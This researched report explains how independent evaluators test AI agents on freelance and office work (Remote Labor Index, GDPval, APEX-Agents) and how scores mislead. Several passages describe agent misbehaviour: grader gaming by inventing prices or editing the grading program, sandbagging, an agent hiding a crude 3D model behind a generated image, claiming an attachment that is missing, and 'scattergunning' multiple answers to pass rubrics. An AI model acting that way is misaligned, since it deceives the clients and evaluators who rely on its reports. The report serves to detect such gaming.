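# Independent evaluation of AI agents on remote work, and how benchmark gaming is detected

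## What an agent evaluation consists of and how its score can mislead

In an independent evaluation of AI agents on remote work, an AI system attempts a complete piece of office or freelance work, and people outside the company that built the system judge whether a client would accept the result. An *agent* is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or a desktop. Evaluators test each agent on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting scores shape decisions about releasing, funding and deploying AI systems.

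A score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. This is called *benchmark gaming* when the model or its developer causes it. Scores can also be too low, often because the evaluator set up the test badly. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how an evaluation works, and unsettled terminology makes it harder. In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was still asking the public, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which terms the field should standardise.

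### From brief to score

Suppose a school emails a lighting wholesaler to ask for 140 ceiling lights, delivered to three buildings, and a sales assistant has to reply with a quote in a spreadsheet. This example is invented, but it closely resembles a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prices a client's request from an Excel sheet and returns an Excel file.

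To turn the school's request into a test, the evaluator first writes a *brief*, which describes the work. Here the work is to prepare a quote for the attached request on the company template, before tax and valid for 30 days. The evaluator also provides the *input files*, which are the school's email, the price list, the discount rules and the template. Many benchmarks also keep a professional's finished work for comparison, as the Remote Labor Index does for its freelance projects. Here that is the assistant's own spreadsheet, with a total of £7,947 for 140 lights at £62 each, less 10% because the order exceeds 100 units, plus three deliveries at £45 each.

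Adding other files to the folder changes what the test measures. With only the four files, the agent has to read and calculate. If the evaluator adds last year's price list and a dozen quotes for other customers, the agent also has to work out which files matter, as an employee would. In the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham review, the agent gets a single fixed prompt and can't ask anyone questions, whereas a real sales assistant could phone the school.

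The agent works in an *environment*, which is the computer it acts on, with whatever files, programs and web access the evaluator provides. This is normally a virtual machine or something similar, isolated so that a mistaken command cannot damage anything outside it. Every attempt should start from a clean copy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that files left over from one attempt can affect the next.

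A language model only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and a loop to work in. It sends the model the brief and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open the price list. The scaffold opens the file and sends back the contents, and the model outputs its next request. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or when it reaches a set limit. Some scaffolds also condense earlier steps when the record grows too long for the model to process at once. If the scaffold drops the discount rules when it does this, the model may produce a full-price quote even though it could have produced the right one. The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic explicitly states. Some organisations call the scaffold a "harness", but others use "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure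 that runs the whole test and records the results.

The limits make up the *budget*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), retries, elapsed time and cost. An agent that needs forty minutes to produce the quote fails under a thirty-minute limit, even if the quote would have been good.

At the end, the agent submits its *deliverable*, the file or files that count as the finished work. The evaluator also keeps the *transcript*, the full record of what the agent wrote, ran and received. The transcript may not match the deliverable. For example, an agent may write that it has attached the quote when the folder is empty. A *grader* then assesses the deliverable. The grader can be a program, a person or an *AI judge*, meaning a model that grades another model's work. The *score* combines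 the grader's verdicts across all the tasks.

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so its score also depends on how evaluators combine attempts. Suppose an agent produces an acceptable quote with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all of them succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 75%, the same agent scores about 98% on pass@3 and about 42% on pass^3. For a wholesaler who will send the school one quote, the 75% is more useful, unless someone will read all three drafts and pick the best.

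### Known answers and judged work

If the only question were the order's total before tax, a program could grade the agent's answer by comparing it with £7,947. Once written, the program could grade every model at almost no cost. It would have to treat "7947" and "£7,947.00" as the same answer, but that is easy to arrange.

Checking the total covers only part of a quote. An evaluator can check some of the rest with a *rubric*, a list of separate requirements against which a grader marks the deliverable: current prices, correct discount, three delivery charges, the 30-day validity, the company template. Yet a spreadsheet could meet all five and still be unfit to send, because the school's name is misspelt or the columns are so narrow that the prices show up as hash signs. A longer rubric would catch those faults but miss others. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes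 this problem and instead has people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Its headline measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

That kind of judgement takes a lot of time. The grader has to read the brief, open the files, compare two spreadsheets and give reasons, and must know the trade well enough to notice what a client would. Competent people disagree, so one opinion is rarely enough. If three people each spend twenty minutes on a deliverable, a benchmark of 200 such tasks takes 200 hours to grade for each agent. AI judges can handle open-ended work, and they cost more than programs but less than people. However, their verdicts can vary from run to run, and somebody has to check a sample against human verdicts.

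Cost also influences which tasks evaluators choose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that automated grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score. A benchmark built from the totals of a hundred quotes would be cheap and repeatable, but it would mostly measure the ability to read price lists and do arithmetic.

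### How the score can mislead

Suppose the evaluator publishes the school task along with the finished spreadsheet. Developers train models on text gathered in bulk from the web, so the next model's training data may include both. An agent using that model could then produce £7,947 without using the price list. This is called *training contamination*, which means that test tasks or answers were in the model's training data. The developer causes it, often unknowingly, but the evaluator made it possible by publishing the answer. Evaluators usually protect against it with a *held-out set* of test tasks, which they keep private so that developers cannot train or tune on them. Most of the Remote Labor Index is private partly for this reason.

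In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer during the test. For example, it searches for the wording of the school's email, finds a site that hosts the benchmark and copies the spreadsheet. Or it finds a previous attempt that nobody deleted. In both cases, the evaluator left the answer accessible. Cutting off web access would prevent the first case, but it would also change the job, because preparing a quote normally involves looking up product specifications. Evaluators can block particular sites instead, but they have to keep updating the list because other sites copy the material. OpenAI uses "contamination" for both answers in the training data and answers found during the run. Distinguishing the two is useful because a transcript can show a web search but not what the model learned in training.

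An agent can also satisfy the scoring system without doing the task as intended, which is *grader gaming*. If the price list has no entry for one of the fittings the school wants, a careful assistant would point that out. The agent instead makes up a plausible price, and the sheet passes a rubric that requires every line to have a price and the total to add up. In a cruder version, the agent finds the grading program in its environment and edits it to report a pass. This is the model's behaviour, but the evaluator is responsible for the gap between the checks and the purpose of the task. OpenAI and many researchers call this "reward hacking", a broader term that can also cover other shortcuts.

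CAISI treats both solution contamination and grader gaming as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote its 2025 account of cheating found in its own tests, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. The model does not have to understand that it is breaking a rule, so an agent can cheat just by using a file someone left in the folder. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, argues that the evaluator's intent matters, rather than the model's, when deciding whether a score is meaningful. This definition also makes comparisons fairer, because if loopholes earn full marks, a model that does the work as intended can rank below one that does not.

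*Overfitting* is improvement on a benchmark's particular tasks that does not carry over to similar new ones, and it can happen without leaked answers. A developer might know that the benchmark consists of quotes on this wholesaler's template and spend months training the agent on thousands of similar ones. The score rises, but when a customer asks for a quote in euros with freight charged by weight, the agent does no better than before. The developer usually causes overfitting, though not necessarily on purpose, since anyone who keeps whatever change raises a particular score will gradually overfit to it.

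Evaluators can overfit too, by adjusting prompts and tools on the same tasks whose results they publish. The International Network advises splitting the tasks into non-overlapping groups: two to five tasks for a first look and, as a starting point, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that nobody examines until the final run.

*Selective reporting* can mislead even when every individual result is correct. A developer nearing a release usually has several candidate versions of a model. It can test them all privately and publish the best score, or use a benchmark score to choose which version to release, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. Each score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest selects for luck as well as ability. Outsiders never see the losing versions. The problem comes from the developer, or from anyone else who runs many configurations and reports only one.

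The size of the effect depends on how many versions there were and how alike they are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model the scores as normally distributed, with a correlation ρ between sibling versions. If all the versions are equally able, it follows from their model that the best of *k* will on average beat the true level by

σ × √(1 − ρ) × *e*ₖ

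where σ is the standard error of one score and *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws. Take a benchmark of 100 quotes on which every version truly succeeds 30% of the time. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. With ten unrelated versions (ρ = 0), the best would score about 37% on average. Sibling versions tend to fail on the same tasks, though, and at ρ = 0.75 the inflation halves, to about 3.5 points. An outside reader knows neither *k* nor ρ and so cannot simply subtract the excess. Yang and Chen's answer is to calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand under different assumptions about the correlation.

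*Weak elicitation* lowers a score, whereas all the problems above raise it. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through tools, time and budget, to get a model's best performance. An agent that has no program to open the company template, or that is stopped after ten minutes, will fail at a quote it could have produced. The evaluator is normally the cause, sometimes because the developer granted only limited access. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI argues that reports should describe it that way.

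No amount of elicitation is neutral. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, points out that a standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, while a scaffold fitted to each model risks being tuned to the test. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating the models, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how they are tested.

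A score can be too low for reasons other than weak elicitation. The brief may omit something the grader checks, so a correct quote fails. The model may also refuse a harmless task because of its safety training, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

### What "independent" can mean

An *independent evaluator* is a body other than the model's developer that runs or grades the test, but some are more independent than others. The most independent write the tasks, run the agents, grade the work and publish the result without needing the developer's approval. A programme that NIST (2026) has launched comes close, since the agency keeps the test data sealed and supplies the metrics and scoring, though developers decide whether to submit a model. Other evaluators rely on a developer for early access or money. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows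 a standard that allows some funding from developers as long as it doesn't depend on the results, leaves the methods and write-up to the evaluator, and bars developers from redacting unfavourable findings. For UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, independence also means having no conflicts of interest when choosing which risks to test. An outside body may also rerun a test that a laboratory wrote, so that the laboratory has still chosen the tasks. A laboratory may instead run someone else's test on its own model, in which case it controls the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and the decision to publish. Some companies use no independent evaluator and "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence is quoted as saying in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

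## Real freelance projects judged by people: the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing. When they published it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the highest reported score was 41.3%. Between those dates the evaluators changed how they ran the agents, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from better models.

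### Where the projects come from

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. They first removed categories in which an agent could not work alone at a computer. Local photography requires someone on the spot, tutoring requires a client and project management requires a team. They also removed desktop applications, which graders could not open in a web browser, and work that graders could not assess straight away, such as search engine optimisation. They excluded most legal work because the documents contain personal information. They left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already complete many of these projects, so they expected to learn little from them.

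For each remaining category, the authors posted a job advert and paid freelancers for samples of work they had already done. 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, at an average of $41 each. The freelancers had an average of 89 previous Upwork jobs. Reviewers then rejected projects that needed contact with other people or produced files the grading platform could not display, among other problems. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including a few dozen from outside this process. The authors found most of those online, and the creators gave permission and reported their hours and price. More than half of the categories are in design, media or architecture. The rest include data analysis, translation, market research and contract law.

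The reviewers kept the clients' wording where they could, but replaced company names and logos and blurred clients' faces. They also checked that the brief and input files contained everything needed for the work.

One project is to redesign an apartment. The agent receives a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. It must produce six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views. For one of the layouts, it must also draw detailed plans of the lighting, electrics, floors and toilet installation. Other projects include five short product animations for a pair of earbuds, a browser game in which players merge falling objects, and an interactive map of national happiness scores.

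The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours because a few projects were very long, up to 450 hours. The median price was $200, the mean about $633 and the total $143,991. The freelancers reported these figures, giving a time for 84% of the projects and a price for 95%. Dividing the median price by the median time gives about $17 an hour, so agents have to match an ordinary freelancer.

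Mazeika and colleagues published ten of the projects and kept the other 230 private. They say they score agents on the private set. But their published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230 (2.5% is six out of 240), so the ten public projects probably count too. An agent that had memorised all ten could gain up to four percentage points.

### How people grade the work

Take the apartment again. A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and studies the professional's plans. The grader then opens the agent's plans on a web platform that can display dozens of file types, including 3D models and architectural drawings, and examines individual files until confident of a verdict. The grader then chooses one of three ratings and writes a justification:

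1. The work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse in quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The work meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

Ratings of 2 and 3 count as successes. If the professional's plans contain a minor flaw, the grader has to excuse a similar flaw in the agent's. If the agent's plans contain a fault that makes them unusable, the grader can fail the project without opening the remaining files. Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to spend at most 20 minutes on each deliverable, and the graders took 11.4 minutes on average.

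The verdict is the majority of three independent evaluations. At 11.4 minutes each, the evaluations take about 137 hours of work for every agent tested. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard page run by Scale AI's research group, lists this workload as a limitation because it prevents frequent testing of new agents. An AI judge would require less human work but is not yet good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a trial in which an AI judge passed the newest models two to three times as often as people did.

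Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost every deliverable in 2025 was a failure, so this figure is weak evidence of how well graders agree on borderline cases. Two graders who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Scale Labs was still quoting 94.4% in July 2026. A new figure would be more informative now, because two graders who each passed 41% of deliverables at random would agree only about half the time.

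The authors' checks are better evidence. They reviewed every deliverable that the graders had passed, to remove undeserved successes. Two of the authors also regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, they calculated that graders could still have been wrongly failing up to 5.8% of deliverables, which is more than twice the best score at the time. Reviewing every success was practical only because there were so few. An agent that scored 41.3% would have about 99 successes to review.

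### Automation rate, dollars earned and cost savings

The automation rate counts every project equally, while two other measures take price into account. *Dollars earned* adds up what the human professionals charged for the projects that the agent completes successfully. *Cost savings* compares the cost of running the agent with the professional's price.

Suppose a test contains three projects: a logo for which a freelancer charged $100, an animation for $200 and a 3D model for $700. An agent attempts all three, and graders accept only the logo. Its automation rate is 33%, but it has earned only $100 of a possible $1,000, or 10%.

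The cost savings depend on which of two published definitions one uses. Mazeika and colleagues call their version "autoflation". It is the fall in the price of the whole set of projects if the buyer always takes the cheapest acceptable option, whether that is the freelancer or any of the agents tested. With only this agent available, the buyer pays $10 for the logo and the full price for the other two projects:

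1 − (10 + 200 + 700) / 1,000 = 9%

Scale Labs instead works out the percentage saved on each project and takes the average, with zero for failures:

(90% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 30%

The second result is higher because a cheap logo counts as much as an expensive 3D model. Both definitions also leave out the $20 the agent spent on the two failed projects and the time someone spent discovering that they had failed. A real buyer can lose a lot of money and time this way when the agent usually fails.

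Manus, a commercial agent that led the original ranking, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, about 1.2% of the total price of all the projects. Its share of the money was smaller because the projects it completed were priced at about $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole test.

### What fails and what succeeds

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written justifications from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. A single deliverable could have several.

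| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the files. The Remote Labor Index paper attributes many of them to agents' inability to check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and operating it.

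Agents succeeded mostly on projects involving audio, images, writing and data retrieval. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated vocals from their accompaniment and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an acceptable interactive chart for the web. In these projects, a model can produce most of the deliverable by writing text or code, or by making a single call to an image or audio tool.

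These percentages describe agents from 2025. Scale Labs repeated them in July 2026 beside the scores of much newer models, which may well fail in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's examples from July suggest that the faults had become subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring, but with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Its animated advertisement and its plans for the apartment were also better than before. The Center for AI Safety said a client would still have rejected all three. Some faults were also harder to spot because the agent hid them. GPT-5.5, for example, used a bathroom picture from an image generator to cover for a crude 3D model.

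### The rise in the top score

The table lists the leading scores in order of publication, with the next-highest scores for the two most recent rounds. Multiplying each rate by 240 gives the approximate number of projects it represents.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
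| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Several reports from July give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the run, so the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. The score corresponds to 35 successes out of those 218. The Center for AI Safety said that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across types of work and levels of difficulty, and that Fable 5 would still score 14.6% if it failed them all. Both the Center and Scale Labs later listed 15.8%. This fits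 38 successes out of 240, including three from the missing projects, although neither organisation gives the count.

The Center for AI Safety says Scale Labs does the grading. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in its coverage of the 16.1% score that the Center's own evaluators do it, but the Center's account is first-hand. Under either account, the people who graded the July results did not work for the models' developers.

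The origin of the November scores is less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new model on 9 November. Two days later, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reported the three scores and attributed them to Anthropic's published comparisons. Hinchcliffe's chart caption credits the benchmark itself to Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) also takes its benchmark charts from Anthropic's model card and announcement.

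It is unclear from these accounts who ran the agents or graded their work. All three scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they probably cover the full test, including the private projects. That would have required cooperation from the Center or Scale Labs, and Scale Labs normally does the grading. But Anthropic could have run the agents itself, with a scaffold and budget it chose. Without a named grader and a description of the set-up, it is safer to treat 41.3% as a developer-published score than as an independent result.

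Hinchcliffe estimates that the top score has doubled about every three months, but warns against extending the trend because the score cannot exceed 100%. The estimate depends on the starting date. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before the evaluators published them. Counting from June would lengthen the doubling time to about four months, assuming the November deliverables were recent.

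### How the set-up changed

The 2.5% result from 2025 may partly reflect weak elicitation. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by tuning the prompts and supplying tools for generating images, speech and video, but the scaffold still made a difference. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a desktop. The researchers expected scaffolds designed more closely around each model to perform better.

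By July 2026 the evaluators had rebuilt most of the set-up:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum spending per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents using Scale AI's desktop scaffold | 24 hours |
| Scaffold | Scale AI's desktop scaffold, the open-source OpenHands, or the vendor's own agent | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, each with a tool for operating a desktop |
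| Software | General tools for commands, files and media generation | More than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, design, video, audio and documents |
| Checking | Left to the agent, with extra instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A separate critic agent |

The newer agents also had a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one and ran at a high reasoning setting. In late July, Scale Labs' page listed the new scores but still described a $30 budget, so a reader could easily have concluded that Fable 5 had achieved 15.8% under the original conditions.

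The critic is part of what the Center calls a *worker-critic loop*. A worker agent first produces a deliverable. The critic, a second agent, then reviews it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. If the critic finds faults, the worker revises the deliverable and the critic reviews it again. The loop ends when the critic finds no more faults or the budget runs out. The Center introduced the loop because worker agents tended to overrate their own work. It reports that the loop improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

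The loop, in which a critic sends work back to the worker, probably matters more than the higher spending limit. In 2025 the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and no agent reached the $30 maximum. The agents stopped early, often with incomplete or broken files, and a higher limit would not have changed that. With a critic, the worker can spend the extra money on revisions. The critic also targets the most obvious faults in the 2025 results, such as an empty file or a video that ends after eight seconds.

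No model on Scale Labs' July leaderboard has a score under both the old and the new conditions, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise comes from the set-up. Running Opus 4.6 with the critic and professional software, or Fable 5 without them, would help to answer this. GPT-5.5's result is indirect evidence. It had the new software, the longer time limit and the critic, but completed only 15 projects, five more than Opus 4.6 had completed under earlier conditions. The new set-up therefore did not raise every recent model far above the old scores. Much of Fable 5's larger gain probably comes from the model itself, perhaps because a better model makes better use of a critic's comments.

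Fable 5's higher budget complicates the comparison with Opus 4.8. The Center set the limit at $150 because Fable 5 costs more per token, and most of its projects would otherwise have hit the limit before finishing. Tripling the budget therefore did not necessarily triple the amount of work the model could do. The Center plans to study more carefully the effect of spending. In the November scores, Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 5.5. If both ran under the same conditions, any general improvement to the set-up since July should have helped both, which suggests that the lead comes from the model itself. Mowshowitz considers the gain enough to show that Fable 5.2 can handle work that was previously impossible for AI. However, he notes that Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two other benchmarks in which a judge assesses deliverables, so the lead does not extend to every kind of office work.

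The new set-up also makes the agents more expensive to use. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted deliverable would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. The $950 figure is an upper limit, since the Center chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust. Still, because the cost of running agents can rise too, a rising automation rate need not mean equally large savings.

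### Missing kinds of work and missing clients

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded. But they describe the test as the broadest of its kind and as highly representative of remote knowledge work. Part of their evidence is that the average project takes about as long as the average of 275 jobs sampled from Upwork. This shows that the projects are realistic in size, but very different work could take just as long.

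The score could overestimate or underestimate how much freelance work agents can do. Leaving out teamwork and customer service may make it too high, while leaving out most writing makes it too low, because the authors excluded writing that AI systems were already good at. Software may also have too little weight. The authors compared their projects with the wider market by classifying Upwork's list of categories, which counts rare kinds of work as much as common ones. They note that the jobs people post are more concentrated in software, where agents are relatively strong.

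Hinchcliffe points out that the 41.3% result does not mean AI could take over 41.3% of jobs. The test covers selected projects that one person can complete alone, while jobs also involve dealing with colleagues, institutions and the law.

A more basic difference from real freelance work is that the agents have no contact with clients. The original prompt told them not to ask questions. A freelancer redesigning an apartment would probably ask how the owner uses the rooms, send a first draft and make changes. The evaluators say they chose projects that did not inherently require such contact and made sure that each brief was complete. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because the agent does not need information that only the client has. It also makes the work easier than real freelance work, where clients often leave out something important and a good freelancer has to notice.

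The agent is at a disadvantage in another respect. Clients paid for most of the human deliverables, so the professional's version may already include changes that a client requested. The agent gets no client feedback before the graders compare its work with that version. The critic agent partly makes up for this, but it works only from the brief and cannot determine what a particular client would tolerate. The owner of the engagement ring might have accepted Fable 5's design after asking it to redo the prongs, but under the test's rules the first version fails.

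## Tasks written by professionals and tasks in simulated offices

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already paid for, so its evaluators could only include what freelancers were free to share. Other evaluators write new tasks or ask professionals to write them, so they can choose the occupations and the files supplied with each task, and decide in advance how to judge the results. OpenAI, the data company Mercor, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley have each built a benchmark this way. Their definitions of success differ so much that one model can score close to 90% on one of these benchmarks and under 50% on another.

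### GDPval: ranking against a professional

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They took each occupation's duties from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o classify them as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its duties, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

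People who work in those occupations wrote the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. Other professionals reviewed each task, five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each. OpenAI says a task takes a professional about seven hours on average, but a few long tasks raise that average, and half the tasks take four hours or less.

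A grader from the same occupation looks at the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the human professional. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the agent's work ranks at least as high as the professional's.

GDPval compares an agent's work with a professional's, whereas graders for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the work. An agent can therefore lose a GDPval comparison with usable work. When OpenAI had a second group of experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the second expert preferred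 GPT-5's version. This is consistent with the graders' overall agreement rate of 71%. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, and the score is informative only as an average over many verdicts.

Human grading takes a lot of time. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take about 2,000 hours if graders did them one at a time, compared with about 137 for the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI also released an automated grader, but still recommends human experts.

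The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI's decision to publish this result suggests that it was not trying to flatter its own models. However, the set-ups were not identical. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its ordinary user interface, to get its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly.

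A win rate of this size saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the reviewing time, *w* the win rate and *H* the time the professional needs alone. On the public tasks, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times faster than the professional, but the professional would finish only 1.12 times faster. At a win rate below about 28%, using the model would cost time. The formula is too pessimistic in one way, since a professional could often repair weak work without starting again. It is too optimistic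 in another, because it leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

The newest scores come from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and also sells training data. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks. The overview doesn't explain how Mercor graded the work, so 88.3% may not be a win rate against professionals and can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 47.6%. Mercor has also written 132 tasks in the same style. On the extended benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8%, and Mercor reports a larger drop for the older Opus 5, from 85.6% to 62.9%. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may be overfitted to the public ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* covers a separate rerun called GDPval-AA.

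### APEX-Agents: finding the right file

The professionals who write GDPval tasks give the agent the files it needs, but in Mercor's benchmark the agent has to find them. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) describe how teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 projects, including one in which consultants advise a wellness company on expanding abroad. Each team spent five to ten days on its project, with one member playing the customer and the others taking roles such as partner or associate. They sent emails, did research and drafted spreadsheets and slides, all of which stayed in the project's folders. A finished project, which Mercor calls a "world", contains 166 files on average.

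The same experts then wrote 480 tasks set in these worlds, 160 for each profession. In one of the shortest, the agent has to give a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. This takes a single division, but the agent first has to find two files, a valuation model and the annual financials of a particular date, and pick the right share price from the first and the right earnings figure from the second. Agents can use mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and other office programs. Mercor turned off web search to make the results reproducible.

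In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to write a message, and in the other 58 it creates or edits a file, so most do not end in a deliverable like those in GDPval. The tasks are also shorter than GDPval's, at an estimated 1.8 hours each. Mercor checked a fifth of them by having experts who had not seen them do the work. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 for the same tasks, and the exercise turned up a minor problem in one task out of ten.

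An AI judge marks each answer against a rubric with about four requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash led the first ranking, in January 2026. It passed 24.0% of tasks, although it met 39.5% of the requirements in an average task.

Mercor ran each agent eight times on every task, and the results show that an overall score can be a poor guide to an agent's chance of success on any given task. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24% overall, succeeded in all eight runs on 13.4% of tasks, in some of the runs on about 23%, and in none on about 63%. If it had a 24% chance on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on about 89% of them, rather than 36.7%, and almost never in all eight runs. Someone choosing an agent for one particular kind of work would learn more from this breakdown than from the overall score.

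In July 2026 Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The rubric only checked whether the right answer was present, so an agent that gave both the median and the mean could pass when only one was correct. Mercor calls this form of grader gaming "scattergunning". Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe the repairs in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per profession and checked with experts that each had a single right answer. Where the original task had left a detail open, they supplied it in an email, spreadsheet or document in the project's folders. A new judge gives no credit for a rubric item when the agent hedges its answer, and the instructions warn the agent about this.

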